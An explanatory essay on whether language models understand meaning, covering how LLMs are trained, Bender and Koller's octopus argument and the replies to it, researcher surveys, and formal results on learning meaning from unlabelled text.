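# Whether Language Models Understand, to What Extent and in Which Way

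## What is being asked, and about which systems

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. They answer questions, translate and write programs, and many people casually say that they understand what they read. Critics, many of them linguists and philosophers, reply that a system trained on text alone has learned the form of language (the patterns in which words occur) but not what the words mean. Part of the dispute is about what the models can do and what goes on inside them. Part of it is about the word "understand", which people apply both to a toddler who fetches the right cup and to a lawyer who sees what a contract commits a client to. Some of it comes from confusion over which system is being discussed, since "language model" can mean a bare predictor of text or a product with much added.

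### How a language model learns

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". These pieces need not mean anything by themselves. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of computation, which change each vector according to the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage. The last layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

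Given the words "The room was stuffy, so she opened the", a half-trained model might give "window" a probability of 0.6, "door" 0.2 and "soup" almost zero. If the training text continues with "window", the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Here the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If the model had given "window" a probability of 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

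During this stage, called pretraining, the only correction the model receives is the actual next token. Nobody shows it a window or tells it whether the sentence is true. Yet a model that reliably ranks "window" high must have learned some connection between stuffy rooms and open windows, and the debate is largely about what kind of understanding, if any, this shows.

To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. It can always pick the most likely token or sometimes pick less likely ones. A silly answer is therefore a single sample, produced under one rule for picking tokens. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against mistaking a particular output for the whole distribution the model has learned.

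### What a 2026 system adds

Few people talk to a model that has only been pretrained. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), which defends language models' command of language, calls such models lousy conversationalists and notes that the public ignored GPT-3 until OpenAI released a further-trained version as ChatGPT. A model's answers can also fail to show what it has learned. Models that have only been pretrained seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked, even though the probabilities they assign can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

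Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, they give it examples of requests with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reasoning models go through another round of training, which teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin stresses that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same parameters that hold the results of pretraining, so the resulting model is not the original text predictor with a filter on top. Many current models also take in images, audio or video, which software converts into tokens as it does with text.

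*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around the model the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the model's requests to search the web or run a program, and feeds the results back in, often for many rounds without human involvement. Some of the system's memory is in the parameters, which stay fixed during ordinary use. The rest is in the current input, which includes the conversation so far, and in files or databases that the product consults.

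These additions can change results a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The best-known argument against understanding in language models concerns the pretrained model only. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and argue that such a system cannot learn meaning even in principle. They exempt systems that also train on reading-comprehension data, and they allow that text paired with photographs or records of interaction could teach some meaning. Most systems people use in 2026 have had training of some further kind, so the argument does not reach them as it stands. (Whether human ratings of a model's answers supply the missing ingredient is much less clear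 than it is for photographs.)

This does not show that these systems understand, only that a critic needs another argument. One is the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols. It is meant to apply to every system that works by manipulating symbols, whatever its training. Conversely, when a product with a search engine and a code interpreter gives the right answer, its success is weak evidence about what the model learned from text prediction alone.

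### Form, conventional meaning and communicative intent

The form of the sentence "Open the window!" is whatever an observer can detect of it, such as letters on a page, sounds in the air, or bytes in a file. Its conventional meaning is what it contributes every time someone uses it in English, roughly a request that the hearer open a certain window. The conventional meaning doesn't specify which window or why. Those details belong to the communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve on a particular occasion. A cook might say the sentence to let smoke out of the kitchen or, on a summer evening, to hear the band across the street. The form and conventional meaning are the same in both cases, but the intent differs. Sentences with different forms and conventional meanings can also express the same intent, as when a guest remarks that the room is stuffy to get someone to open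 the window.

Bender and Koller use these distinctions to define understanding as the step from an expression to the speaker's intent. They say the hearer first recovers the conventional meaning, then works out the intent from the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. They hold that both kinds of meaning involve something outside language. An intent is about something, usually in the world that speaker and hearer share, and a conventional meaning must at least let someone check a sentence against how things are. Not everyone accepts this definition, but both sides can use the three terms.

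Pretraining on text gives a model only the form of language. Long before language models existed, people were asking how much of the rest, such as meaning, is reflected in that form.

### The distributional hypothesis

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris published *Distributional Structure*, a study of how far one can describe a language by recording which elements occur next to which. Its central observation, which Harris credited to Leonard Bloomfield, is that linguists often explain a fact about usage as "due to meaning", but when they look further they frequently find a regularity in the distribution of the words themselves. Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson quote this observation in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021). In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth summed up the idea by saying that you know a word by the company it keeps.

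A reader can guess what an invented word means from the words around it. Someone who reads "She poured the tea into a chipped tovel" and then "The tovel has lost its handle" will guess that a tovel is something like a mug, though no one has defined the word or pointed at a tovel.

*The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) collects several common wordings of the hypothesis. In a version from 1965, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A version from 1995 adds the condition that enough text be available. Lenci and Sahlgren's textbook, *Distributional Semantics*, reverses the direction, so that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. A learner that sees only text needs this last version, because it has to infer meaning from contexts alone. Researchers used it well before current language models, in programs that gave each word a vector based on its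 contexts, so that words used in similar ways had similar vectors.

In all these wordings, the hypothesis is about similarity between words. The reader who guesses that a tovel is like a mug already knows what mugs are. A learner who did not already know what any word meant would find out that "tovel" is used like "mug" and "mug" like "cup", but it is not obvious that this would ever teach it what a mug is. Bender and Koller accept that models pick up such similarities, but regard them as only a weak reflection of meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* draws a more hopeful lesson from Harris. If what people mean affects what they write, then a model can learn those effects from the writing. Both sides agree that meaning leaves traces in text, but disagree about what a learner has once it has learned them.

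### The dispute since 2018

The current round of the debate began with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in words hidden from a passage. Keller and Eisenmann recount that BERT did so well on the standard tests of question answering and language understanding that those tests were soon of little use for telling models apart. BERT's developers wrote of training a model that "understands sentence relationships", and Google advertised BERT's ability to understand the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller collected phrases like these and argued that they were gross exaggerations if they meant humanlike understanding, and needed definitions if they were technical terms.

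Their paper appeared in July 2020 and is best remembered for an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate messages about things it has never seen. The same year, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that text has to be supplemented by perception, action and social contact.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published in March 2021. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase describes a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper was notorious before publication because Google had wanted it withdrawn, or its employees' names removed, and Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had lost her job in the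 dispute that followed. People now use the phrase as a complete theory of what language models are, but Lin points out that it began as shorthand for a wider critique of the models' size, the origin of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do. The remark about meaning was one part of that critique.

Sahlgren and Carlsson had posted their reply to the two critiques of 2020 a month earlier, and the journal version followed in September. The "singleton fallacy" of their title is the mistake of treating a word like "understanding" as the name of one uniform thing. They proposed asking to what extent, and in which way, a model understands.

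That advice has had mixed success. In 2025 some philosophers and linguists still held that language models have syntax but no meaning. Others granted them one part of meaning, knowing what follows from what, but denied that their words refer to anything. A third group thought the models' internal structure might resemble the world closely enough to give their words some reference.

Defenders of the models have also challenged the critics' assumptions. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak in taking a language to be the totality of its texts. If that is right, the demand for something deeper than patterns of use comes from certain theories of language, and a model of language need not meet it. But this is a very thin notion of language, and a critic who cares about the link between words and the world will object that it changes the subject. Keller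 and Eisenmann reject a different argument, that models merely memorise patterns because their training task is simple. They think this rests on a misconception about optimisation, since a simple goal can produce complicated mechanisms.

Lin takes a position between the camps, arguing that current models have a good deal of what Lin calls functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. This is similar to the 2021 proposal, although two kinds of understanding may well be too few.

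### How researchers divide

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. It reported on 327 respondents, each with at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, or about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how far a model understands.

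Although respondents split evenly overall, agreement varied widely between groups. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Among men, 58% agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's main association, so agreement in a more representative sample might well have been below half. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and respondents were told to use their own preferred definition, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

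A later poll suggests that opinion has shifted towards crediting models with understanding. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields from NLP to neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked which abilities on a list current systems such as ChatGPT lack. Only 36% chose language understanding, compared with 59% for reasoning. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since 2022. Yet only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems are intelligent.

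The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 2022 statement was about what a text-only model could someday do, while the later question was about products already on the market and went to a different mix of people. Leaving a box unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent thought the systems had the trait. On the same list of things that systems like ChatGPT might lack, 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, though hardly any of them can have thought that ChatGPT has a body. The 36% is better read as the share willing to say outright that the systems lacked understanding, before any of the systems of 2026 existed.

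## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The doubters' most explicit argument is still the one Bender and Koller published in 2020, after two years of debate that began on Twitter. They conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" makes this a claim about what is possible in principle, so if it is right, a bigger model or more text will not help.

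### The definitions and the premises

Bender and Koller write E for the expressions of a language and I for communicative intents. E × I is the set of all pairs of an expression and an intent, including absurd ones, such as "Open the window!" paired with the wish to find out when Malala Yousafzai was born. They define meaning as the relation M ⊆ E × I, which contains only the pairs (e, i) in which people can use e to evoke i. One expression can belong to many pairs in M. For example, a cook can say "Open the window!" to clear smoke or to hear a band outside. Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving i given e.

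Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s. C belongs to a whole language, such as English. The hearer uses C to get from e to s, but may then have to do some work to get from s to the speaker's communicative intent, i. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where the hearer has to realise that "China trip" refers to a person who has recently been to China.

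Both M and C pair expressions with something outside language, even if it is as abstract as a bank account. A language model's training data contain only the expressions. Bender and Koller hold that a model cannot learn from these alone what each expression is paired with, and therefore can learn neither M nor C.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that expressions by themselves carry too little information to teach meaning. This claim is not logically necessary, since people often infer things they cannot observe from effects they can. Bender and Koller support it partly with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's point that someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They otherwise rely on thought experiments.

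Bender and Koller claim more than Searle did. In Searle's Chinese room the answers are perfect, and he asks whether producing them involves any understanding. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They are therefore making a claim about behaviour, which experiments can bear on, as well as a claim about what deserves to be called meaning.

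### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time can predict accurately how B will answer A. O also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and treats them as more or less interchangeable. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

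At first A wants small talk, and O can reply well enough. People exchange messages about their day mostly for company, and a reply only has to fit what came before it. Bender and Koller thus grant that form alone could produce a passable chatbot.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the means. But B had often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about mangos and nails, words that occur in similar contexts, so O sends that reply. A may be quite happy with it. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies all the meaning, by assuming that the sender had something in mind and then finding a sense for the words. If so, a reader's satisfaction with a reply is poor evidence that the writer understood.

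Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. A stock phrase is no longer enough. According to Bender and Koller, a useful answer requires an accurate mapping from words to real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking. O would be exposed at this point if A survived the bear.

The paper's first readers asked many questions about the plot. They suggested, for example, that B might never have heard of bears either, and that people may often be vague and unhelpful too. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, collected these replies from the conference's online chat. Bender answered in the chat that the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input, and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. Michael accepts this and reads the octopus as an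 illustration, not a test for machines to pass or fail.

### Java programs and unlabelled photographs

O has to learn English and also think up good advice, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The training data include no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The trainer then gives the model a program and asks for the result of running it.

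Intents are easy to define for a programming language. When a program e runs, it computes a function i from inputs to outputs, and the meaning relation for Java contains every such pair (e, i). The meaning of a program that doubles numbers is the function that takes 3 to 6 and 10 to 20. Bender and Koller say that code alone shows how people write such programs, but not what a machine does with them.

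In a parallel case for English, a model trains on English text and also receives a very large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting any photograph to any sentence. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, or says that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!" and asks what is cute. The right answer to the first question is a number, and the right answer to the second is a region of the picture.

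Bender and Koller agree that both tests are patently unfair, because the model's training did not connect Java programs to their execution or English to pictures. Someone who knows what Java programs mean can execute them, and someone who knows English can answer questions about a picture, but the model can do neither. In the slides for their conference talk, they say that a learner needs access to the outside world so that it can form guesses about what speakers intend and test them.

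Bender and Koller cite studies of children as support. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants growing up with English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone hidden behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either.

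That inference is weak. Television gave those children pictures along with speech but no person to interact with, so the finding counts against adding photographs to text almost as much as it counts against text alone. The studies also describe only how children learn, so they don't show what a different kind of learner could extract from text containing far more words than any child hears.

### The bear question put to real models

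Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given a prompt in which someone with only some sticks was being chased by a bear, the model generated, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more helpful prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice and the survivalist starts to answer. They printed the first five continuations the model generated. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and give the bear all the sticks later. In another, the survivalist recommends that Robinson place the sticks over his head, which would stop his heart and take away his fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the model generated advice to hug the bear and die.

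GPT-2 had clearly learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but its answers were useless, which Bender and Koller attributed to its not knowing what the words meant. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

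This prediction had failed by 23 July 2020, less than three weeks after the conference opened. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen had given several of the prompts to GPT-3, then a pure text predictor, and that it got the arithmetic right. It also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, but Michael is unimpressed by this because Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully and the training text almost certainly included very similar advice, for instance from the National Park Service. It is harder to dismiss the arithmetic, which Bender and Koller had themselves chosen as an example of a world outside language.

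But GPT-2's failures were never good evidence for their view. As Michael points out, GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, not to give sound advice or correct sums. A page that opens with a man shouting about a bear is probably a story. One of the arithmetic continuations turned into a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from *Frozen*, and dialogue of that kind can easily contain wrong sums. A model may have learned something that it doesn't need in order to continue the prompt plausibly.

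The claim about behaviour is also hard to test. Koller said in the conference chat that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Michael notes that this is a weak commitment, since it means only that there is some test the system will fail, and no list of passed tests can refute that.

Bender and Koller's treatment of machine translation has the same weakness. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. If any success can be explained this way, their claim that text alone cannot teach meaning is part of a definition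 and no longer a prediction.

### Inexperience, or a missing sense?

Sahlgren and Carlsson asked their colleagues the bear question. One suggested throwing the sticks at the bear, another asked whether bears really live on islands, and a third asked whether the questioners had been drinking on the job again. Sahlgren and Carlsson jokingly concluded that none of their colleagues understood natural language.

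Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that O lacks experience of bears, which is different from lacking eyes and hands. Anyone can face an unfamiliar situation, whatever senses they have. To show that text is the obstacle, a critic would need an example of a learner that had read a great deal about a subject and still failed because it had only read about it. Sahlgren and Carlsson find no convincing example in either of the 2020 critiques. They add that O could always answer "I'm sorry I have no idea", which would be a meaningful reply even though it would not help A.

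This objection succeeds against the bear story, because O has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model may have read many survival guides. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But this assumes that O memorises, and they had described O as generalising from one word to another. A system that has learned the rule for addition, for example, does not need an infinite list of sums.

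Sahlgren and Carlsson's reply to the Java case is weaker. They say that a model trained only on code lacks experience of running it, and that more text could supply what is missing. That is true, because one could print each program's outputs beside its code. But Bender and Koller can reply that these outputs are what they had left out. What lies outside the Java language is largely inputs and outputs that one can write down, so the same line of text can be both form and a record of meaning.

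The photographs are a harder case for Sahlgren and Carlsson, because the questions about the dogs require a connection between words and pictures, and it isn't obvious how further reading would provide one. Sahlgren and Carlsson favour training on images as well as text, and deny only that anyone has shown images to be necessary.

### How much a small foothold could teach

Sahlgren and Carlsson's other reply is that meaning affects form, so a model can learn those effects from text. This does not yet answer the argument, because Bender and Koller agree that what O learns reflects what A and B meant. The difficulty is recovering that meaning from what O learns.

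In the Java case, the training data may already contain a link between code and its meaning. GitHub has many unit tests, which are short pieces of code that specify what another piece of code should return. Colleagues pointed this out to Bender and Koller before publication, and the two conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. The learner would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

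Michael doubts that the learner needs any such equipment. A common kind of software test begins `assertEquals(f(x),` and continues with the value that the function f should return for x. If f doubles its input and x is 3, the next token will nearly always be 6. A model that has to predict this token does best by working out what f returns, although nobody has told it what a test is. The code contains other clues. For example, programmers nearly always pick out items in a list by whole numbers that fall within the list's length, which gives the model evidence about how those numbers behave.

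However, as Michael also points out, programmers choose which cases to test, so a learner that can only read may be unable to separate their habits from the machine's behaviour. Someone who could run programs could tell the two apart by trying an unusual input. Researchers have since studied mathematically how much programmers' tests can teach a reader.

Michael offers another version of the octopus thought experiment for ordinary language. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" means. O then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light and dark, warm and cool, saturated and washed-out colours. O can now pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael argues that O must have learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater, from the messages,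 and partly on land, from the examples.

Bender partly agreed with this in the conference chat, writing that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way. Bender did not claim that this would be easy or that such systems existed, but it is still a large concession. If a learner that knows only how words relate to each other can start using colour terms after a few examples of light and dark, then it had learned most of what it needed before it saw the examples. The remaining claim is that some part of meaning, possibly quite small, has to come from somewhere other than text.

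In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a set of undergraduate teaching materials, Guerzhoy (2024) questions whether a text-only learner needs even that. Astronomers began predicting the movements of lights in the sky before they knew why the lights moved. Unlike the astronomers, O cannot influence what observations are made, which Guerzhoy notes may affect how fast it learns. But Kepler, too, got much of his data from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. O might consider every possible theory of the world above the sea and keep the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy uses questions for students to bring out that, without a preference for simple theories, O would have a practically endless number to choose from.

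The comparison makes the octopus's task look easier than it is, because astronomers already knew a good deal about objects and motion before they studied the sky. Guerzhoy also suggests that O could use the tides to work out which words are about tides, but then O would share the experience of those tides with A and B. Guerzhoy recognizes this problem and offers π and the gravitational constant as clues that don't depend on observing the same thing. Nobody knows whether a real learner could start from π and work out what "coconut" means.

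Guerzhoy concludes only that there is no clear reason to think the task impossible, which is enough to answer an argument that it is impossible in principle. Guerzhoy also offers an explanation for the failed prediction about arithmetic, and cites work by Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2023) in which small models learned to add integers. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller made too little allowance for a learner's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make it settle on one account of the data over another. These biases can lead the learner to a model of the data that matches the world the data describe.

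### Whether intent is the right test

Sahlgren and Carlsson also criticize defining understanding as retrieving intents. They imagine a simple chatbot, perhaps entirely scripted, that calls a restaurant to book a table. It follows a plan, so in a sense it has an intent, and it sorts whatever the restaurant says into a fixed list of possible intents. On Bender and Koller's definition, this bot would seem to understand language more fully than a language model with near-human scores on reading comprehension. Sahlgren and Carlsson call the comparison nonsensical because the two systems do different jobs and no single scale of understanding covers both.

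The definition does not require this ranking. The bot retrieves a few intents from a narrow range of sentences, so it covers only a very small part of M, and its developers supplied even that. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, holds that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity" for communicative intent and that some language systems have none. This is compatible with a booking bot having a little. But the example does show a drawback of the definition. Whatever lets a model answer hard questions about a passage counts as understanding only if it amounts to retrieving an intent, yet much of what people ordinarily call understanding a text looks more like following what it says.

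Intents are also hard to identify. Sahlgren and Carlsson ask whether they belong to words, to sentences or to a whole novel. Speakers are not always the best judges of their own intents. This makes M vague and awkward to write as a set of pairs, but it does not make the relation unreal.

Their charge of dualism is weaker. They say that the critics' arguments inevitably place meaning in a private mental realm, where an inner self has intentions and then puts them into words. Bender and Koller do mention hypothetical worlds in a speaker's mind, but in the Java case the intent is a function that a machine computes, not something mental. The argument needs something outside the language, which can be public, such as a dog in a photograph.

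Sahlgren and Carlsson do agree with Bender and Koller that a language model has no intent of its own. They write that the model produces output only when prompted, and that the human operator typically supplies the intent. They were writing in 2021 about models that only responded to prompts.

### Bender's later statements

Bender still holds her position in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* quotes this line and calls the parrot comparison an insult to people's intelligence, since it would make ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users "credulous dolts". But the number of users proves little. Bender and Koller had already explained, in their account of the catapult message, how intelligent people can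 find sense in words that nobody meant, and in the 1960s people became attached to the very simple chatbot ELIZA even when they knew it was a program.

The same commentary makes a better argument by citing a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, which reported that language models had passed the Turing test. O was supposed to fail a weak form of that test. But the models had received further training after text prediction, so their success does not establish what prediction alone can achieve. The study still shows that one can no longer expect conversation to expose a chatbot quickly.

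Bender's most recent full statement of the argument is a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender 2026). Bender shows the audience a sentence in Japanese, then breaks it into words and adds English glosses. Someone who knows the grammar and vocabulary can work out the text's conventional meaning, but Bender calls this "only the first step". A listener then uses common sense and how the remarks connect to determine what the speaker has publicly committed to, and further reasoning leads to conclusions that the speaker may disown.

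In Bender's example, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, and B objects that they never said so. Bender describes conversation as a joint activity in which people work out each other's intentions. Readers do something similar when the author is absent, by imagining the mind behind the text.

This account shows well how much a hearer adds to the words. It gives less support to the claim that a learner could not acquire that skill from text, because anyone can follow the quarrel about the umbrella from a written record, without seeing the rain. The example separates meaning from the words on the page, but the 2020 argument also requires that nobody could learn the connection between them from text, however much they read.

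### What holds for a pure text predictor

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that only predicts text, and for such systems part of the conclusion is beyond dispute. A system that has received only text cannot look at two fruits and say which is the coconut. Michael observes that this is trivial, because such a system has no way to take in an image.

A more interesting part of the argument also holds. On their definition, understanding an utterance means working out what the speaker wants at that moment, and the evidence for that is often in the speaker's surroundings. A model can't learn from earlier reading that the kitchen is now full of smoke. But a person receiving the message by telegraph couldn't see the smoke either, so the example shows a limit on what a hearer can find out at the time, not that the hearer never learned English.

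The premises do not support the claim that text prediction teaches nothing of M or C. The claim requires training text to be only form, and Bender and Koller's own concessions make it doubtful that web text qualifies. They accept that reading-comprehension datasets go beyond form, because these specify how pieces of text are related in meaning, and that unit tests can supply partial grounding. The web contains similar material, such as schoolbook passages followed by questions and answers, and code followed by its output, all of which a model is trained to predict as strings during pretraining. If a file of questions and answers can teach some meaning when a developer labels it as a dataset, there is no clear reason why it would teach none when it appears on a web page.

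## What can be proved about learning meaning from text

In Python, the line `x = 3; assert x == 3` stores the number 3 under the name x, then stops the program with an error if x is not 3. Programmers want their tests to pass, so most such assertions in finished code are true. Bender and Koller had conceded that clues of this kind might give a learner partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner with unlimited data could learn from such clues, and proved one encouraging and one discouraging theorem.

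They see a parallel in ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns," which asserts that two descriptions fit the same animal. It is reasonable to expect people to write such sentences more often when they are true.

### The oracle and the standard of success

Merrill and colleagues write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value, or denotation, of an expression e in a context κ. The context is the text to the left and right of e. In `2+6+4`, the expression `2+6` has nothing to its left and `+4` to its right, and its value is 8.

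The assertion oracle is an imaginary source that tells the learner whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. In symbols, ℵ(e, e′ | κ) is 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise. The oracle gives the learner much more information than a real collection of code, which contains only the tests that programmers chose to write. A learner that fails with the oracle would therefore also fail with ordinary tests, but one that succeeds with the oracle might still fail with ordinary tests.

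A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Formally, for every expression e and context κ, either ⟦e | κ⟧ equals the value e has when it stands alone, or e is not valid in κ. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, but Python is not, because `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`.

The learner succeeds if it can emulate the language, which takes two programs. The first, μ, may question the oracle and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, receives two representations and a context, and has to decide without the oracle whether the expressions have the same value there. Emulation requires δ to be right every time:

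⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1.

The same two programs must work for every language in the class under study. Merrill and colleagues liken μ's output to the representations inside a trained language model.

This standard concerns only how expressions relate to each other. Merrill and colleagues accept that if understanding means identifying objects in the world, a system without grounding cannot understand in any direct sense. They wanted to examine Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system could not even emulate understanding.

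### Why sums are learnable

By Theorem 1, a learner with the oracle can emulate all strongly transparent languages. The proof is a program a few lines long. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle about each one until it finds a string with the same value as the given expression.

The program compares `2+2` with `0`, `1`, `2` and `3` without finding a match, then stops at `4`, which is equal to it. It also stops at `4` when given `4`, and at `5` when given `2+3`. It represents each expression by the position of the matching string in the list, so δ only has to check whether two positions are the same. The search always ends because the list contains the original expression, which is equal to itself. Under strong transparency, two expressions that are equal on their own are equal in every context where both can occur, so the same check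 works in all of those contexts.

Merrill and colleagues extend the proof to other relations between expressions, such as entailment, but the representations become enormous tables. Even for sums, the program has learned only which expressions are equivalent, and nothing in it connects `4` with the number of legs a dog has.

Theorem 1 gives the learner an oracle and unlimited time, which no trained model has. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested a more realistic learner. They generated over 800 million equations in a small logical language, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T means true, F false, ∧ "and" and ∨ "or". They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 only to predict this text. It could classify new expressions as true or false with an average accuracy of 97%, although no equation in its training had a bare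 T or F on either side. Wu and colleagues present this as an answer to Bender and Koller's remark that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals".

The result depended on the training text, however. When Wu and colleagues left out equations of the form a = a, a classifier they trained on the model's internal activity could not tell equal expressions from unequal ones.

### A number that no set of tests can find

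For the negative result, Merrill and colleagues invented a family of languages made up of short Python programs. Each program defines a function, `leq()`, that returns whether n is less than M. Some programs print the result of `leq()` and others print `True`. The number n varies from program to program, but M has the same value, m, in every program of a language. Each language has a different m, which may be infinity, and the learner doesn't know it.

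To emulate the language, the learner has to know when `leq()` and `True` have the same value, which is whenever n is less than m. Suppose it asks the oracle about every n from 0 to 999 and always gets a yes. It would get the same answers whether m were 1,000 or infinity, because every n it asked about is less than both. The two languages first differ at n = 1,000, where `leq()` is false if m is 1,000 and true if m is infinity.

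Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the learner must stop at some point to produce a representation. If it stops at a million, it will have received the same answers for a language with m = 1,000,001 as for the language with m = infinity. μ therefore produces the same representations for both languages, and δ must return the same result for both at the next number, which will be wrong for one of them. So no learner can emulate the whole family from assertions (Theorem 2).

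A learner that counts upwards will find any finite m as soon as it gets a no. If m is infinite, the learner can never confirm it, because no number of yeses rules out a later no. This problem disappears if n has an upper limit. Merrill and colleagues point out that the learner can then find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million.

This theorem is weaker support for Bender and Koller than it may seem, because it does not distinguish learners that only read from learners with access to the world. Someone who could run these programs, but not look up M, would see a series of `True`s and could not rule out a later `False` either. The learner fails because it has only finitely many observations, whatever their source.

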